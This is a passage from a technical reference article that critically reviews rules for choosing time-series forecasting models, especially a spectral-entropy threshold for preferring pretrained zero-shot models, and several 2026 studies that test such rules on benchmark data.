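These mistakes add very little to the forecast error. For the spare part, the same formulas with an α of 0.1 give SBA an expected squared error only about 0.2% below Croston's for one month ahead, and about 1% below for the six-month total. Most of the error comes from the randomness of demand, which neither method can remove. This may be why the rules still worked with inexact cut-offs in a 2008 case study that Petropoulos and colleagues describe.

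SBA also does well as a fixed default. Babai (2014) describes an independent test in which SBA beat Croston's method on 18,750 items stocked by Britain's Royal Air Force. The filter is most useful for products that sell in every period, which are SBA's weakness because an α of 0.1 makes its forecast for them 5% too low.

The cut-offs apply only to the choice between these two methods. When Syntetos compared SBA with ordinary exponential smoothing just after a demand, the interval cut-off rose from 1.16 to 1.33 as α rose from 0.05 to 0.20. The formulas assume that demands are independent and that their distribution never changes, so they don't cover trends, seasonal patterns or models that learn from many products.

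An average interval of 1.32 means that 24% of periods have no demand, but this doesn't justify using 24% as the cutoff for intermittent demand. *Why do zeroes happen?* (2025) notes that some practitioners switch methods at 10%, 15% or 20% zeros, and calls these thresholds arbitrary.

### The thresholds for Ω

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a rule for choosing between families of models by Ω alone.

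- If Ω is above 0.5, the forecaster should shortlist only pretrained models used zero-shot.
- If Ω is below 0.4, simpler models such as ARIMA or DLinear should be about as accurate and cost less to run.
- Between 0.4 and 0.5, the forecaster should weigh other factors, such as the computing budget, how quickly the forecast has to arrive, and whether the data have gaps or sudden changes.

The researchers attach three conditions. The series should be stationary and have more than 1,000 time steps, and its own patterns should matter more than outside shocks such as traffic accidents or policy changes.

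The length condition rules out a lot of business data. A thousand steps is about six weeks of hourly data or just under three years of daily data, but 19 years of weekly data and 83 years of monthly data. Without the stationarity condition, the rule would recommend a pretrained model for a random walk. The researchers don't mention screening their 28 benchmark datasets for stationarity, so they may have set the thresholds partly on data the rule doesn't apply to.

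### The controlled experiments

The study has two parts, and the researchers trained models themselves only in the first. They used synthetic signals with Ω between 0.2 and 0.8, hourly energy generation data, hourly traffic data, and heart rates that Fitbit wristbands recorded every minute. Each model took 512 time steps as input and forecast the next 96. The models were DLinear and three versions of TimeLLM, which adapts a language model to forecasting. One version used Llama 3.2, another used GPT-2, and the third had the same design as the Llama version but started from random weights.

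The error measure was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value. In the synthetic and energy data, errors fell by 20% to 40% as Ω rose from 0.3 to 0.7. The pattern was weaker for traffic and heart rates. The researchers suggest that gaps in the data partly explain the weaker pattern, since people take their wristbands off and some roads are empty at night.

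The heart-rate result is weaker than the paper implies. It reports a correlation of −0.38 from 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.72 to −0.11. The method it names gives an upper limit of +0.11, so the printed minus sign seems to be an error, and the data are compatible with no relationship. The paper also reports the same four correlations, to two decimal places, for both squared error and sMAPE. Two different error measures are unlikely to agree so closely in all four domains, so one of the labels is probably wrong. That weakens the claim that the pattern holds for both measures.

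More importantly, these experiments do not test the rule, because none of the four models was a zero-shot time-series model, the family that the rule recommends at high Ω. In the closest comparison, which is in the appendix, DLinear's lead over the Llama version of TimeLLM grew as Ω rose, by about 88 percentage points per unit of Ω across the four domains. At that rate, the lead would widen by 35 points between an Ω of 0.3 and one of 0.7. The researchers conclude that DLinear does best on strongly seasonal or repetitive series and that pretrained models become more relevant as predictability falls, which is the opposite of what their main rule recommends.

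There are two reasons not to give this contradiction much weight. First, Llama was pretrained on text, and starting from its weights instead of random ones brought little benefit overall. A model pretrained on time series may behave differently. Second, the evidence is limited, because the test series in each of the three real domains came from only three levels of spectral entropy. The rank correlations between Ω and DLinear's lead were 1.00 for energy, 1.00 for traffic and −0.50 for heart rates, but three points fall in perfect rank order in a given direction by chance one time in six. The synthetic data had seven levels, so its correlation of 0.79 is more informative.

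If large models were generally better at exploiting regular patterns, TimeLLM should have gained on DLinear as Ω rose. It did not, so the case for preferring pretrained models at high Ω depends entirely on the second part of the study.

### 51 models on 28 datasets

The second part uses published sMAPE scores from the leaderboard of GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with datasets from fields such as energy, healthcare and finance. It compares four families of models: 19 zero-shot models, 11 that GIFT-Eval labels "pretrained", nine deep-learning models trained on the data, and five statistical models. The researchers report that zero-shot models had a 20% to 60% advantage over the statistical and deep-learning models on datasets with an Ω above 0.5. The advantage disappeared at low Ω, and below 0.2 all four families did about equally badly.

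The formula divides the difference in error by the zero-shot models' error. A 60% advantage therefore means the other family's error was 60% higher, so switching to zero-shot models would cut the error by 37.5%, not 60%. A 20% advantage means a cut of about 17%.

The paper gives a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ for the correlation of −0.65 between Ω and error. A correlation of that size across 28 independent datasets has a p-value of about 0.0002, which is still convincing evidence of a link. The published p-value fits a sample of about 168, the product of 28 datasets and six model types, so the researchers probably counted each dataset six times.

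The rule depends on the link between Ω and the zero-shot advantage, for which the evidence is weaker. With 28 datasets, the rank correlation of 0.56 for the advantage over deep-learning models has a p-value of about 0.002, which is reasonably strong evidence. The correlation of 0.23 for the advantage over statistical models has a p-value of about 0.23, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong nearly a quarter of the time. The study therefore gives little reason to use Ω to decide between a pretrained model and a statistical model such as ARIMA.

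Some of the pattern may also come from how the researchers compared the families. They appear to have averaged the error within each family, and the five statistical models include the plain naive forecast, which repeats the last value. This works badly on strongly seasonal data, which tend to have a high Ω, so this one model could make the whole statistical family look worse there. A forecaster would leave it out and use the best statistical model.

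At low Ω, sMAPE can hide differences between models. When the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast gets the maximum sMAPE of 2, whether it misses by one unit or a thousand. Irregular series with many zeros tend to have a low Ω, so sMAPE itself could account for some of the convergence between families.

The thresholds are approximate. The researchers chose 0.4 and 0.5 from a smoothed curve in which each local fit used about 11 datasets (40% of the total), and they did not estimate how much the thresholds might change with other datasets. Preparing the data differently can also change Ω by more than 0.1, the gap between the two thresholds.

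They also computed Ω from whole datasets, including the test periods, and averaged it across variables where a dataset had several. They acknowledge that this could bias the results, but say the controlled experiments, which measured only the input to each forecast, showed similar patterns. Those experiments support the link between Ω and error, but not the zero-shot advantage, which they measured only on whole datasets.

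### Two groups of pretrained models

GIFT-Eval uses the label "pretrained" more narrowly than usual. Some large forecasting models had seen parts of the benchmark during their original training. According to Wang and colleagues, these models were retrained from scratch on data that did not overlap with the tests, and the benchmark labels them "pretrained". The "zero-shot" models kept their original weights. A user would run both groups the same way, without further training.

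The advantage grew with Ω only for the zero-shot group. The "pretrained" group showed no consistent pattern compared with statistical or deep-learning models. The researchers suggest that retraining somehow weakened these models on highly predictable data, and that the choice of training data matters as well as model design.

Part of the difference may also come from comparing different generations of models. The "pretrained" group includes Lag-Llama, the original Chronos models and two early versions of TimesFM, while the zero-shot group includes newer models such as TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and Toto. The comparison can't separate this from the effect of retraining, because the researchers did not test any model with both its original and retrained weights.

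The paper names Moirai and Chronos as examples of models to shortlist when Ω is high. But its appendix places all five Chronos entries in the group that showed no pattern, along with Moirai2, the newer version of Moirai. Only the three older Moirai models are in the zero-shot group. A high Ω is therefore not evidence in favor of every pretrained model.

### The shortlist and the fixed default

The researchers never tested their rule as a selector by measuring its regret, although the leaderboard already contained the errors they needed. They could have set the thresholds on 27 datasets, applied the rule to the remaining one, and compared the best shortlisted model with the best of all the models on that dataset. Repeating this for each dataset would have shown how much accuracy the filter loses and whether it does better than always using the single best model.

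The reported averages suggest that the filter would not improve accuracy. Zero-shot models are better at high Ω and about equal to simpler models at low Ω, so using them on every dataset should be at least as accurate on average as following the rule. According to the study, the main benefit of switching to a simpler model at low Ω is lower computing costs. The filter could still improve accuracy if it identified the datasets on which simple models are clearly better, but the paper's most prominent example has an Ω of 0.66. Statistical models beat zero-shot models on that dataset by nearly 50%, which by the paper's formula means about half the error, and the researchers could not explain why.

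Wang and colleagues describe Ω as a first pass before validation (testing models on held-back data). They suggest computing Ω, dropping the model families that look unsuitable, and validating the models that remain. They argue that this saves hours or days of training, and that Ω gives a reason for the choice that carries over to new datasets, whereas a validation score only identifies the best model on one dataset.

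Validation after the filter guards against a poor choice within the shortlist, but it can't bring back a model the filter has dropped. On the dataset with an Ω of 0.66, a forecaster following the rule would have validated only zero-shot models and never found out that statistical models had half the error. Keeping one or two simple statistical models on every shortlist, whatever the value of Ω, would avoid this with little extra computation.

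## Whether the thresholds hold on other data

Wang and colleagues set their thresholds for Ω on 28 datasets and did not test them on others. Several studies from 2026 can be used to check those thresholds, as well as simpler rules based on length, noise and seasonal strength. Only one of these studies tested whether Ω predicts which model performs best. The others measured the same or similar properties and recorded which model performed best, so we can still check whether the relationship runs in the expected direction.

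### Break-even points on 30 datasets

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Nicholas Tan Jerome and Frank Simon of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology asked how much training data a classical method needs before it beats a pretrained model used zero-shot. They call this amount the break-even point. They took 30 public datasets, reduced each to a single series (often by averaging dozens of series) and set aside the first 60% for training. They trained four methods that they group as classical (seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and gradient boosting) on the latest 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of that training data. At each size, they compared the best of the four with the best of six pretrained models from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families. Every model received the history before each test window, so the training size affected only how the classical methods were fitted.

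The zero-shot models won at every training-set size on 16 of the 30 datasets. Classical methods needed 5% of the training data or less to win on six datasets, and at least 20% on the other eight. On two of those eight, the zero-shot models moved ahead again at full size, so they led on 18 datasets when all the training data was used.

The term "break-even" is misleading for the six early cases. In all six, a classical method won at the smallest size where the researchers could fit one, so there is no sign that it was ever behind. In three of them (exchange rates, solar power and weather), the best classical method at full size was seasonal naive, which learns nothing from more data.

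The study also limits two classical methods, ARIMA and ETS, by fitting them to at most the last 200 training points and allowing them a seasonal cycle of at most 24 steps. They therefore could not use the daily cycle in readings taken every 15 minutes, which is 96 steps long. Some of the zero-shot wins on high-frequency data might disappear against better-configured competitors.

Jerome and Simon then tried to predict the three categories from training length, seasonal strength, the noise ratio and the average autocorrelation over 50 lags. They trained a random forest on 29 datasets, predicted the remaining one and repeated this for each dataset. The forest did worse than always guessing the most common category, with 12 datasets right (40.0%) against 16 (53.3%). It identified none of the six early cases and two of the eight late ones. Because there were so few examples of each category,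 this is only weak evidence that the features are useless, but it gives good reason not to trust a classifier trained on 30 datasets. The researchers suggest using more than 50 datasets.

### A rule for short series and a pilot for the rest

The one rule that held is to start with a zero-shot model when there are fewer than 700 training points and the seasonal strength is at least 0.05. Ten of the 30 datasets meet both conditions, and no classical method won on any of them with less than 20% of the training data.

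The rule is weaker than this record suggests. The researchers required at least 15 points and one full seasonal cycle to fit a classical method. Six of the ten datasets were too short, so on those there was nothing to compare the zero-shot model with. A forecaster with only ten months of data could not apply the rule properly, since measuring yearly seasonality takes at least two years of data. The cutoff of 700 is also imprecise. The largest short dataset had 579 training points and the next largest dataset had 4,383, so any cutoff in between would have fitted equally well.

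The researchers call the rule final on five datasets and provisional on the other five, where classical methods overtook zero-shot models as the history grew. With all the training data, zero-shot models led on six of the ten datasets (60%), the same share as across all 30. For someone who already has the whole history, the rule therefore adds nothing to a general preference for zero-shot models.

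Jerome and Simon turned their findings into a two-step procedure.

1. If the series has fewer than 700 training points and a seasonal strength of at least 0.05, use a zero-shot model without fine-tuning it (training it further on the user's data). Compare it with classical methods again as more data arrive.
2. Otherwise, run a pilot. Train the four classical methods on 5% to 10% of the data, compare the best of them with the zero-shot model, and let the winner guide the choice.

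The advice against fine-tuning has good support. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, improved on the best zero-shot model by more than 5% on three datasets but was more than 5% worse on 11. In the worst case, a short weekly series, the error rose by 52%.

The study does not evaluate how well the procedure selects a model family, so the figures here are this reference's own rough estimate from the study's published table. The procedure picks the family that performs better on the full data for 24 of the 30 datasets, compared with 18 for always choosing zero-shot. The average MASE falls only from 0.83 to 0.81. This estimate is generous because it uses the same test windows for the pilot and the final forecast, and it assumes that the forecaster knows the best model within each family.

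The gain is small mainly because of the first step. The M3-Monthly series has 49 training points and a seasonal strength of 0.72, so the first step would send it straight to a zero-shot model, which had a MASE of 2.061, compared with 0.602 for ARIMA. Choosing the better family on every dataset would lower the average MASE to 0.74, and this one series accounts for more than half of that improvement over always using a zero-shot model. All the classical fitting in the study, at every training size, took about an hour on an ordinary processor, so on a short series it makes more sense to skip the first step and run the pilot on the full training history.

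### The thresholds for Ω on the same datasets

Jerome and Simon list every dataset's spectral entropy and the errors of the best zero-shot and best classical models, so the thresholds for Ω can be checked against their results. Spectral entropy was not one of the random forest's four features. The counts below are also this reference's own calculation, with Ω taken as one minus the listed entropy.

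| Ω | Zero-shot model leads, all datasets | Zero-shot model leads, series with over 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 12 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Below 0.4 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 2 |

The conversion assumes that the researchers divided the entropy by its maximum. They don't state this, but all 30 values lie between 0.17 and 0.76, and noisy series such as hospital admissions would normally have an entropy well above 1 without that division. They also don't mention a taper. Small differences in preparation could move some datasets across a threshold, because four of the 30 lie within 0.01 of one.

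The middle column supports the rule only weakly. Zero-shot models lead on 63% of the 19 high-Ω datasets and 33% of the six low-Ω ones, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in five.

The results are similar when measured by forecast error. Using the best classical method when Ω is below 0.4 and the best zero-shot model otherwise gives an average MASE of 0.77, compared with 0.83 for using zero-shot models throughout. But 90% of that improvement comes from M3-Monthly, and most of the rest comes from the hospital series, which has 50 training points. Both are far shorter than the rule's minimum of 1,000 time steps, so neither should count in this comparison.

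The right-hand column includes only the 16 series that are long enough. Only two have an Ω below 0.4. The zero-shot model was far better on road traffic (0.429 against 0.698), and a classical method was barely better on the flow of the Saugeen River (1.105 against 1.117). Switching to classical methods on these two would have made the average worse. Across all 16, the rank correlation between Ω and the zero-shot model's relative lead is about −0.2. That is too close to zero to mean much with 16 points, and its sign is the opposite of what the rule implies.

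The table is too small to refute the rule. It includes only two low-Ω series, which provide almost no evidence about low Ω, and four of the eight wins on long, high-Ω datasets come from two electricity transformers, each recorded at two sampling rates. The models differ too. Chronos-Bolt was the best zero-shot model on 20 of the 30 datasets, and it belongs to the group for which Wang and colleagues found no link between Ω and the advantage. The table does show that a high Ω is not a safe reason to drop classical methods from a shortlist, since they won on seven of the 19 high-Ω datasets.

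Two of those seven score among the highest in the table. The exchange rates, with an Ω of 0.82, drift like a random walk. They have no cycle for a pretrained model to continue, so its best forecast differs little from repeating recent values.

On solar power, with an Ω of 0.83, seasonal naive had a lower MASE than the best zero-shot model (1.133 against 1.339). Solar output follows a daily cycle, which seasonal naive reproduces by copying the previous day. The remaining variation comes mostly from cloud cover, which past output probably does little to predict. But on pedestrian counts, with an Ω of 0.73 and almost the same seasonal strength, the zero-shot model had a much lower MASE than seasonal naive (0.381 against 1.291). Foot traffic differs between weekdays and weekends, and Chronos-Bolt uses enough history (up to 2,048 hours) to capture that difference.

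Checking seasonal strength alongside Ω would have caught some of the misses. Three of the high-Ω datasets have a seasonal strength below 0.05, and classical methods won on all three. Zero-shot models led on 12 of the other 16. This pattern turned up after the fact in a small table, so it needs testing on new data.

### What the power spectrum leaves out

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *The Spectrum Is Not Enough*, give a mathematical reason to expect failures of this kind. A power spectrum records the strength of each wave in a series but not its phase, which is where the wave is in its cycle at a given time. Two series can therefore look very different but have the same spectrum, and so the same Ω.

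The spectrum determines the autocorrelations, which are all that a linear forecasting model can use, so it also determines how well the best linear model can do. Any further gain has to come from nonlinear patterns, such as a distinctive shape that tends to precede a jump, and the spectrum contains no information about those.

The researchers tested this by scrambling real series, randomizing the phases while keeping the strength of each wave and the distribution of values almost unchanged. Ω changed by at most 0.014 on the electricity and traffic data. They then compared Chronos-Bolt with a linear model, giving both the same 512 past steps. On the electricity data, Chronos-Bolt's squared error was 9.0% lower than the linear model's on the original series and 8.8% higher on the scrambled ones. On the traffic data, it was 10.9% lower on the original series and 10.8% higher on the scrambled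 ones. These are medians over only eight series per dataset.

They also tested Ω directly as a selector. On seven benchmark datasets, they set a threshold using six and predicted whether Chronos-Bolt would beat the linear model with the same history on the seventh. Ω had a balanced accuracy of 52.4%, while guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the cases Chronos-Bolt won and the cases it lost, so a selector can't score well by always predicting the more common outcome.

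A different measurement, which compares two quick forecasts on the training data, reached 73.2%. One forecast comes from a linear model, and the other finds the most similar past stretches and copies what followed them. If copying works better, the series contains repeating patterns that a linear model misses. This comparison takes more computation than a Fourier transform but far less than training a neural network.

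Cakiroglu and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with the one by Wang and colleagues. Most of Chronos-Bolt's advantage over a linear model with a short history came from linear patterns in the longer history. These patterns appear in the spectrum, so Ω could in principle rank them, but it did not in their own experiment. Ω had a balanced accuracy of 24.0%, much worse than guessing, in predicting whether a linear model would gain from reading 48 steps instead of 12. Another index based on the spectrum reached 79.2%, so the spectrum did contain the information needed for the prediction.

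The relevant comparison for a forecaster is the one that gives each model the same length of history. DLinear, one of the simple models that Wang and colleagues recommend at low Ω, is linear and can process a long history with little compute.

### Hard series in Alipay's traffic data

In *QUITOBENCH* (2026), Xue, Zhu and colleagues at Ant Group built a benchmark from the workloads of applications on the payment platform Alipay. They sorted 1,290 series into eight groups of about equal size, by whether trend strength, seasonal strength and forecastability were above or below 0.4. Their forecastability is the same quantity as Ω, although they average the spectrum over segments. Every series has at least 5,900 time steps, so they all meet the length condition.

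They compared three pretrained models, used zero-shot, with five specialist models trained on the Alipay data. The table gives the mean absolute error of four of the eight.

| Model | Type | Ω above 0.4 | Ω of 0.4 or less | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.230 | 0.403 | 1.8 |
| CrossFormer | Specialist | 0.174 | 0.390 | 2.2 |
| PatchTST | Specialist | 0.185 | 0.420 | 2.3 |
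| DLinear | Specialist | 0.245 | 0.501 | 2.0 |

All the models do worse on the hard, low-Ω series, but the pretrained model, Chronos-2, worsens less than the others. CrossFormer's error is 24% below that of Chronos-2 at high Ω but only 3% below it at low Ω. PatchTST goes from clearly better than Chronos-2 to slightly worse. DLinear is 7% worse than Chronos-2 at high Ω and 24% worse at low Ω. A forecaster who followed the thresholds on this data would therefore choose wrongly, replacing the pretrained model with something like DLinear on the series where DLinear is furthest behind.

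The length of the input history may explain part of this. Xue and colleagues averaged results over inputs of 96, 576 and 1,024 steps. For series recorded every ten minutes, 96 steps cover only 16 hours, so a zero-shot model's input did not include a full daily cycle, while a specialist could learn the cycle in training. That would hurt the pretrained models most on regular series. With 96 steps, the average error was 0.343 for the specialists and 0.455 for the pretrained models. With 1,024 steps, the pretrained models had the lower error, at 0.245 against 0.299 for the specialists. The paper does not break the results down by Ω and input length together, so it is unclear whether the pattern would hold for a forecaster who supplies a long history.

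Seasonal strength separated the winners better than Ω did. Chronos-2 beat CrossFormer in all four groups with strong seasonality, though by less than 2% each time. CrossFormer won in all four groups with weak seasonality, and its largest leads (48% and 26%) came where Ω was also high. The exchange rates in the Karlsruhe data also combine weak seasonality with high Ω. According to the paper's text, pretrained models won in six of the eight groups, which does not match these figures.

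The results are also sensitive to the exact cutoff of 0.4. When the researchers lowered it to 0.35, the series below it had a lower average error than those above it (0.238 against 0.317). They attribute this to the small number of series left below the cutoff, but it is still a reason not to read much into an Ω of 0.36 or 0.42.

### Test data from after the models' release

A pretrained model that wins zero-shot on a public dataset may forecast well, or it may have seen the data during training. Most results so far, including the original evidence for the thresholds, have this weakness. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, avoided it by forecasting only from 1 January 2026 onwards. They report that all six of their pretrained models were already public by that date. They compared these models with four classical methods and three specialists on 2,254 series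 from Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, Danish electricity and exchange rates.

Pretrained models won clearly in five of the seven groups. On electricity, the Theta method ranked first, although several pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, no two of the 13 methods differed significantly. The researchers then measured seasonal strength and spectral entropy on the input data to see whether either explained this pattern. The last column below is calculated from their published errors.

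| Group | Seasonal strength | Spectral entropy of changes | Pretrained gain over best classical method | Pretrained gain over best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 0.10 | 0.93 | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 0.00 | 0.92 | 28.4% | 10.7% |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 0.06 | 0.87 | 16.9% | 21.1% |
| Weather, hourly | 0.77 | 0.69 | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| Air quality, hourly | 0.34 | 0.84 | 12.6% | 0.9% |
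| Electricity, hourly | 0.47 | 0.83 | −10.6% | 5.9% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 0.00 | 0.93 | Not significant | Not significant |

Neither measurement accounts for the gains. The largest gains are on Wikipedia series with almost no measurable seasonality, and the exchange rates have the same entropy as daily Wikipedia views but no gain. (The exchange rates' entropy is 0.93 here and 0.18 in the Karlsruhe table because Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured the changes instead of the levels, so the thresholds for Ω don't apply to these figures.) Apart from exchange rates, the gain over classical methods tends to rise with entropy, again contrary to the rule. But three of the six remaining groups are Wikipedia series, so this pattern may be particular to Wikipedia.

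Moghadasi and Ghaderi think it does. TimesFM's developers say they trained it mostly on Wikipedia page views, about 100 billion data points running to late 2023. The training data could not have included page views from 2026, but it included many similar series.

To test this idea, the researchers ranked the six pretrained models against each other on every series, which removes differences in how hard the series are overall. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia and 0.09 places better elsewhere. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001), but it is small.

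TimesFM's particular training data does not explain the whole Wikipedia result. On daily views, the best TimesFM model had a MASE of 0.689, against 0.928 for the best classical method. Chronos-2 scored 0.734 without that training data, so it showed most of the same advantage over the classical method. The Chronos models may also have learned from similar series, which is hard to rule out when developers disclose their training data only in summary. The finding is reported as an association and rests on one domain and one forecast date.

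Familiarity is still worth checking before choosing a model. Finding out whether the developers list data like one's own takes a few minutes, and this information can't be obtained by measuring the series.

### Rules and shortlists scored by their hits

Two further studies scored selection rules by how often they found the best model. In *Why Model Selection Fails in Time Series Forecasting*, Akinci and Martinez-Morales (2026) tested rules that many forecasters would recognize. The rules assign ARIMA to series with low noise and strong correlation between neighboring values, and a random forest to series with high noise. Of the remaining series, strongly seasonal ones get ETS and the rest get the naive forecast. The rules picked the best model in 12.5% of cases.

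That is one case out of eight, from four datasets with two horizons each. Even if the cases were independent, the result would be compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. Picking at random among four models would produce one hit or none more than a third of the time.

Some of the misses also made little difference. On the tourism data, where the rules choose a random forest because of the high noise, its error was 1.0526 and the best model's was 1.0511. But on the Bangladesh grid data, the rules seem to have led to the naive forecast, whose error was 24% above the best. Using ARIMA on all four datasets would have kept the average error within 7% of the best available, compared with about 11% for the rules. The study gives no reason to adopt the rules, though four datasets are too few to reject them.

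*Beyond Static Leaderboards* tests more cases with a more elaborate method, CaFE (Capability-Focused Evaluation). The researchers defined eight structural features, including trend, multiple seasonal cycles, intermittency and dependence on other series. They strengthened one feature at a time in real series, for example by making a trend steeper, and measured whether each model's forecast changed by the right amount. For a new dataset with a pronounced feature, they shortlisted the three models that had responded best to that feature on other datasets.

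This shortlist scored 145 hits in 211 cases (68.7%), compared with 138 (65.4%) for the overall leaderboard and 140 for a shortlist based on accuracy on the altered series. The researchers call the improvements modest. The response scores helped on series with several seasonal cycles (14 hits out of 22, against 12 for the leaderboard) and on groups of series that move together (9 out of 11, against 6).

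On trending series, they got 22 hits out of 39, compared with 25 for the leaderboard. This is probably because a straight-line extrapolation responds almost perfectly to a steeper trend, so it gets a top score for trend even where it forecasts badly. The study counts only hits, so the seven extra hits could improve accuracy a lot or hardly at all.

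## Fitting and testing a filter on your own series

A forecaster with enough series can set a filter's thresholds on a sample of them instead of using published ones. *The Complexity Router*, by Kavin Soni, Vamshi Guduguntla and Debanshu Das of Google, shows how to do this when choosing between a pretrained model and a specialist model that needs less compute. Its main test uses 4,227 daily series from the M4 competition, with forecasts 14 days ahead. The resulting data filter uses four measurements of each new series.

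### From forecast errors to thresholds

The procedure has five steps.

1. Split the series at random into a calibration set (40%, or 1,690 series) and a holdout set (60%, or 2,537 series).
2. Run the candidates on the calibration set and keep the pretrained model and the specialist with the lowest average MASE. On M4 Daily these were Chronos and DLinear, ahead of TimesFM 2.5 and PatchTST.
3. Measure four features of each history: spectral entropy, the coefficient of variation (here over all values, including zeros), seasonal autocorrelation, and trend strength, which here means how well a straight line fits (R²).
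4. For each feature, sort the calibration series into ten equal groups, or deciles, and find the first one in which the pretrained model wins on more than 60% of series. The value at the edge of that decile becomes the threshold.
5. Send a series to the pretrained model if it meets at least k of the four conditions, and to the specialist otherwise. Choose the k that gives the lowest MASE on the calibration set.

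On M4 Daily, the thresholds were a spectral entropy of at least 0.398, a coefficient of variation of at least 0.407 and a seasonal autocorrelation of at least 0.994. The fourth condition was a weak trend, where the researchers had expected the pretrained model to win, but it never applied because none of the low deciles reached 60%. The best k was 1 in 98 of 100 random splits, so a series went to Chronos if it met at least one of the other three conditions.

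As an alternative to voting, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to estimate from the four features the probability that the pretrained model will win. They used the pretrained model for a series when that probability was at least 0.5.

These thresholds don't transfer to other data any better than the earlier ones. In an earlier version of the paper, the same features gave thresholds of 0.24 for spectral entropy and 0.22 for the coefficient of variation on M4 and road traffic data combined. The scale of the entropy is unclear. The printed formula does not divide by the maximum, so a random walk with 500 frequencies would score 1.62, yet at most 31.6% of the M4 holdout series reached 0.398. The code probably either divided by the maximum or did not subtract the mean from the series. Forecasters who fit their own thresholds can ignore the difference in scale, as long as they calculate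 each feature the same way every time.

The seasonal autocorrelation is also easy to misread, because the researchers didn't remove trends before computing it. For a random walk, the correlation between values seven days apart is roughly 1 − 21/n, which reaches 0.994 at about 3,500 observations. The condition therefore seems to select long, drifting series, whether or not they have a weekly cycle.

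The 60% rule needs a lot of series. With 1,690 calibration series, each decile has 169. If the two models were equally likely to win on every series, the chance that at least one decile of a given feature would pass 60% would be about one in 25. With 200 calibration series, each decile has 20, and the chance rises to about three in four. With three groups instead of ten, it falls to about one in eight. The rule also counts wins regardless of size, so a forecaster who cares about average error could set the thresholds on the average difference in MASE instead.

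### Results on M4 Daily

Chronos and DLinear were almost tied on the holdout series. Chronos had the lower error on 50.3% of the series, and its average MASE was 0.027 lower.

| Rule | Share sent to Chronos | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear for every series | 0% | 1.233 |
| Random assignment | 31.6% | 1.225 |
| Chronos for every series | 100% | 1.206 |
| Vote, any one condition | 31.6% | 1.179 |
| Logistic regression, same share | 31.6% | 1.179 |
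| Logistic regression, usual cutoff | 51.6% | 1.172 |
| Oracle, same share | 31.6% | 1.072 |

The vote did better than either model alone because it split the series into two groups, and a different model did better on each. Based on the figures in the table, Chronos appears to have been ahead by about 0.17 on the series assigned to it, and DLinear by about 0.04 on the rest.

The vote improved on always using Chronos, the single best model, by 2.2%. The researchers report that it closed 30% of the gap between random assignment and the oracle, and 20% of the gap between Chronos and the oracle. It also ran the pretrained model on less than a third of the series, though the savings depend on what each model costs to run.

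The vote beat Chronos in all 100 random splits, by 0.027 on average, so the result doesn't depend on which series were in the calibration set. But the splits are not independent tests, because any two holdout sets share about 60% of their series and every split reuses the same forecasts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on the main split, −0.041 to −0.013, better reflects the uncertainty.

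Most of the gain came from seasonal autocorrelation, which alone beat Chronos in 97% of splits, with an improvement of 0.023 on the main split. Spectral entropy and the coefficient of variation were unreliable on their own, beating Chronos in only 59% and 50% of splits. Requiring two conditions instead of one also made the rule unreliable. It beat Chronos in 63% of splits, and the share of series it sent to Chronos ranged from 5% to 44%.

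At its usual cutoff, the logistic regression had a lower error than the vote, but it also used Chronos more often. When set to send the same share of series to Chronos as the vote did, the regression beat the vote in only 23% of splits.

The models may have nearly tied partly because Chronos received only the last 30 days of each series, although every history had at least 93. Pretrained models tend to forecast better with longer inputs, as the Alipay results showed, so a forecaster should calibrate with the same length of history that the models will receive in use.

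### A portfolio from two sources

The researchers also combined the M4 series with series from 862 hourly traffic sensors and fitted one rule to the whole portfolio, without giving the source of each series as an input. On the traffic data, the pretrained model TimesFM 2.5 had a much lower error than DLinear, with a MASE of 0.621 against 1.118.

The vote sent every traffic series and 40.2% of the M4 series to a pretrained model. It beat using pretrained models for every series by only 0.005 on the main split, with a confidence interval that included zero, and by 0.014 on average over the 100 splits. This time, the logistic regression had a lower error than the vote in 93% of splits when both sent the same share of series to a pretrained model, and its error was 0.010 lower on average.

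The vote did worse here because its thresholds had to suit two very different sources. It sent all the traffic series to the pretrained model, so any improvement had to come from M4, and this works out to about 0.006 per M4 series on the main split. Thresholds fitted to M4 alone had gained 0.027.

A forecaster usually knows where a series came from and can use that information directly. Using TimesFM for all the traffic sensors and the M4 thresholds for the M4 series would have improved the portfolio average by about 0.022, close to the 0.026 from the logistic regression at its usual cutoff.

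### A protocol for testing the rule

The following protocol works for any selector that chooses between models before running them.

1. At an early forecast origin, choose the candidate models and fit the rule using only the calibration series.
2. Apply the rule to other series at a later origin, after the outcomes used for calibration are known.
3. Compare its average error with that of the single best model, and with random assignment that sends the same share of series to each model.
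4. Repeat the test with new splits and with models retrained from new random seeds.
5. Run the whole test again when a better candidate becomes available.

Soni, Guduguntla and Das chose their models on the calibration set, made both comparisons and repeated the splits. They trained each model only once and did not test a later origin or newer pretrained models.

#### Hindsight

Representing the pretrained models by whichever one did best on each series rewards luck, because that choice can only be made after the outcomes are known. Suppose two models each have an error of either 0.8 or 1.2 on any series, with equal probability and independently. Both average 1.0, and no selector could predict which will do better on a given series. Picking the lower error afterwards gives 0.8 three times out of four, for an average of 0.9.

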